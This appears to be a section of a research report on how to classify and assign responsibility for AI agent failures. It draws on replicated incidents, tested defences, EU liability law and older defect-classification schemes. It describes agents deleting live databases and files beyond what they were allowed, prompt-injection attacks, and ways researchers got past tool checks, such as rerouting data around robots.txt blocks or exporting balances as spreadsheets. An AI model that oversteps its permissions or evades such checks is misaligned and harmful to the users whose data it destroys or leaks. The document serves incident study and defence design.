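If control matters so much, an investigator could ignore the origin and name whoever granted the permission the agent used. This rule correctly identifies the party that could most easily have prevented the failure in seven cases: PocketOS, Kiro, Grok, DataTalks.Club, OpenClaw, Cline and UK AISI's test. It is partly right in Anthropic's security tests, because Irregular had left the network open.

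The rule picks the wrong party for Replit. It picks the company that connected the agent to live data, but under the strict scoring the correct answer is Lemkin. It is also wrong for EchoLeak, where it picks the customers who deployed Copilot because they gave it access to their files. Those customers had no setting that would have stopped the attack. The rule gives no answer for Anthropic's two sets of bugs because Claude used no permission to do the harm.

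| Rule | Hit | Partial | Miss | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin labels | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Origin labels, nearest one only | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Origin labels, generous reading | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Whoever granted the permission | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whoever granted the permission, with suppliers as preventers at Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The scoring favours the permission rule because permissions are mostly settings. The rule's practical advantage is more convincing, since an investigator can usually find out which credential an agent used long before anyone knows why. For example, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether Kiro chose badly, but Amazon and its employees agree that the engineer's access was too broad.

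The word "granted" is hard to apply here, however. Crane created the token at PocketOS and left it in a file, but he never gave it to the agent, and Railway decided what such a token could do. An investigator who names Crane is making a judgement about responsibility that the rule was supposed to avoid.

### Who could have installed each defence

ROGUE-AI offers a separate check on the idea that control matters more than origin, because Wang and colleagues reran many of their rebuilt incidents with defences in place. They took the defences from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes and sorted them into four kinds. The table totals their results for five models and lists who could install each kind of defence.

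| Defence | Party able to install it | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in adapted versions | Tasks finished by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18% to 33%, depending on the model | | 94 of 234 (40%) |
| Instructions to the model, or labels on outside text | User, deploying organisation or product maker | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | Not reported |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | Tool provider, deploying organisation or product maker | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |
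| Confirmation by the user | Product maker, with the user's time | 0 of 135 | Not tested | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Tracking where data came from and where it goes | Product maker | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |

Each defence ran on a different selection of incidents, so small differences between the rows mean little. The researchers made adapted versions for only 25 of the 62 replications that had defences. These versions kept the harmful action but changed its form to get past the defence.

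None of the four defences requires retraining the model, but training still affects how well the written ones work. In sessions with instructions or labels, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 39, while Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 10 of 39. A deploying organisation that relies on written rules therefore depends on the model developer for how well those rules work.

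Checks on tools worked well until the researchers adapted the hazard. In one replication, a check blocked the pages that a website's robots.txt file listed as off-limits to automated visitors. The researchers moved the data to a page the file didn't list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. In another replication, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances. The researchers adapted the hazard by requesting the balances as an attached spreadsheet, which the check didn't scan. Both checks detected one form of the action rather than its effect.

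A better check can add very little overhead. In one attack, someone changes a tool after the user has approved it. When the product stored only the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When it compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every use, harm followed in none of 16. The product maker is the natural party to make that change, because the user sees the same name before and after the attack.

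Confirmation's perfect result in the table came from tests with a simulated user that approved only actions the task called for. Real people get tired and click "yes", or switch the prompts off, as Grigorev did. Only GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation. The other four models together finished a larger share, 81 of 108 tasks compared with 551 of 952 without any defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.6-luna may have waited at the prompt, or that the user refused a step the task needed.

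Tracking data had the best overall record, with little harm even in adapted versions and the highest share of finished tasks for GPT-5.6-luna. But it is designed for leaks and hostile text, and would not obviously have stopped the agent at Replit, which didn't need to move data to destroy it.

Wang and colleagues also tested warnings on replications in which a model had already caused harm in at least two of three sessions. Without a warning, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. When a note after each tool's output named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 session in 40, and the other models in at most 62%. Repeating the user's rule left the rate of harm at 67% to 80%.

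A tool's provider could add such warnings, but only for hazards it already knows about. If Replit had known enough to warn the agent that its command would alter live data, it could have separated the databases instead. Warnings are more useful for dangers the agent's work makes unavoidable, such as a storage service's command for deleting a volume.

### Control in European law

European lawmakers have also tied liability to control. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that go on the market from that date. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product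 went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

Under the European Union's rules, an injured person doesn't have to find the origin of a failure inside an agent. If a defective model makes the whole product defective, the product maker and the model developer can each be liable for the full damage, and they can argue about their shares afterwards. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. According to the recitals, which explain the rules, a maker remains liable for harm from a product it designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour, and a warning does not make a defective product safe.

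Few victims in the table could claim under these rules, even if the incidents happened next year. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. That rules out claims for the databases of SaaStr, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

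The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded the directive's return, while the centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation.

### One incident or the whole class

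The case for classifying by origin is stronger across many events than for a single one. When a model developer corrects a bad behavior, the correction reaches every product that uses the new model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approval step costs each firm $200 a year, that better training costs the developer $10 million a year, and that both work equally well. For one firm, the approval step is cheaper. At 50,000 firms the two cost the same, and beyond that number training is cheaper. Training also protects firms that never turn on the approval step.

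The assumption that training works equally well is doubtful. In ROGUE-AI, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than the five main models but still caused harm in 12% of sessions. It caused no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had. In one of these, Apple's iCloud service had replaced a user's files with empty placeholders to save disk space. An agent that copies the placeholders and then deletes the originals destroys the files. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code both destroyed the files this way in every session.

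The placeholder case shows the value of a fix in the model. A product maker could program its harness to download placeholder files before moving them, but that would remove only this hazard. A model that checks what it has copied before deleting the original should also avoid similar losses that engineers haven't anticipated.

Progress against prompt injection is easier to see. Across twelve replications of published injection attacks on real products, the five main models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. This was partly because the hostile text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. The researchers later reran eight of these attacks, in some cases after restoring missing details of the product. Five of the eight succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini, while between zero and four succeeded against each of the five main models.

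Resistance to attacks did not carry over to ordinary hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions where the danger came from untrusted instructions, but it caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. Sorting failures by origin, rather than only by the damage done, lets a developer see this difference and tell which habits training has improved and which it has not changed.

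Newer models might do better because they have read about these incidents. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each of the 108 replications. The models named the right incident for only 12, and at least one current model still caused the harm in 7 of those 12, about the same share as in the rest. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement overall, although it could explain the result for any one incident.

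These gains support training as a way to reduce a whole class of failures, but training can't replace controls in an individual deployment, because a firm with a live database can't accept a model that still makes the mistake in one out of eight risky sessions.

Labels are also useful once the immediate danger is over. In two of the cases, engineers could stop the harm without knowing the failure's origin, but they needed to know it to make a lasting repair. Retraining Claude would not have fixed the compiler bug of 2025. Sealing Irregular's network protected other companies from the next test, but it left Mythos 5 just as reckless in any job that needs the internet.

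### A classification built to find the faulty stage

Software engineers have tried before to label defects in a way that shows where attention is needed. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes an IBM scheme with eight defect types, each associated with stages of development. A "function" defect, for example, requires a formal design change to repair and points to high-level design, even if a tester finds it months later. An "assignment" defect needs only a few corrected lines and points to the coding stage.

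The programmer chooses the defect type based on the repair just completed. Chillarege and colleagues at IBM avoid asking where a defect was introduced, because programmers can only guess at the answer. They write that such classifications make "good opinion surveys" but do not measure the development process. Classifying agent failures by the four origins requires answering almost exactly the question they rejected.

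Labelling agent failures by their repair would be easier and would probably point to a capable party more often. But when different companies control different parts of an agent, the repair shows only who responded to the failure, and another company may have left a worse defect untouched. IBM ran every stage of its own development, so a programmer could make the repair wherever it belonged. Replit could not retrain Claude, and it repaired the part it owned.

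Users of the IBM scheme also draw conclusions from many defects together. In one project, the number of defects almost doubled in the final period, and function defects grew to nearly half of the total. Chillarege and colleagues concluded the team should have reviewed the design again instead of testing harder. They already knew the project had gone badly, so the example shows that the method can explain trouble, but not that it would have predicted it. Still, a company with thousands of logged agent failures could look for similar patterns. A sudden rise in deletions of the wrong folder after a harness update would be informative even if the label on any one deletion were doubtful.

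Their scheme separately records the trigger, the condition that makes a hidden defect cause a failure. IBM engineers had believed that timing usually triggered a type of memory corruption in the company's MVS operating system. In the records, timing accounted for only 12.4% of cases, and unusual boundary values were the main trigger. Money was therefore better spent on reading the code carefully than on testing with more kinds of hardware. Agent failures have triggers too, such as an hour of idle time in Claude Code or a summarised conversation in OpenClaw. Recording these would give testers conditions to reproduce before anyone has agreed on the origin.

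### How the form shapes the findings

A list of possible causes also influences what investigators notice. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators found reflected those assumptions. Investigators then usually turned the causes into specific problems to fix.

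Relying on the four origins can lead to the same mistake. They don't cover deliberately granted permissions or missing alarms, so an investigator who uses only those categories might never record Replit's shared database. An investigator who instead follows the permission rule and looks only for permissions will never discover that a model ignores direct orders.

Using several categories at once reduces this risk. Ezell and colleagues point to an aviation system that describes an accident at four levels: the organisation, its supervisors, the conditions in the cockpit and the unsafe act. In their own scheme for AI agents, a prompt injection can have two causes, the product's weak filtering and the hostile web page, so each responsible party can see what it could change.

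What an investigation finds also depends on what can practically be fixed. *What you find is not always what you fix*, a 2010 follow-up by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, reports from interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden that many investigations stopped once they reached causes that already had a practical remedy. The scoring rule has the same limit, since it counts only measures that were available at the time and puts settings first. That suits a search for the party that could most easily have prevented a failure. But if Anthropic had stopped investigating when it closed the network in July 2026, it would not have found the recklessness that it reported in September.
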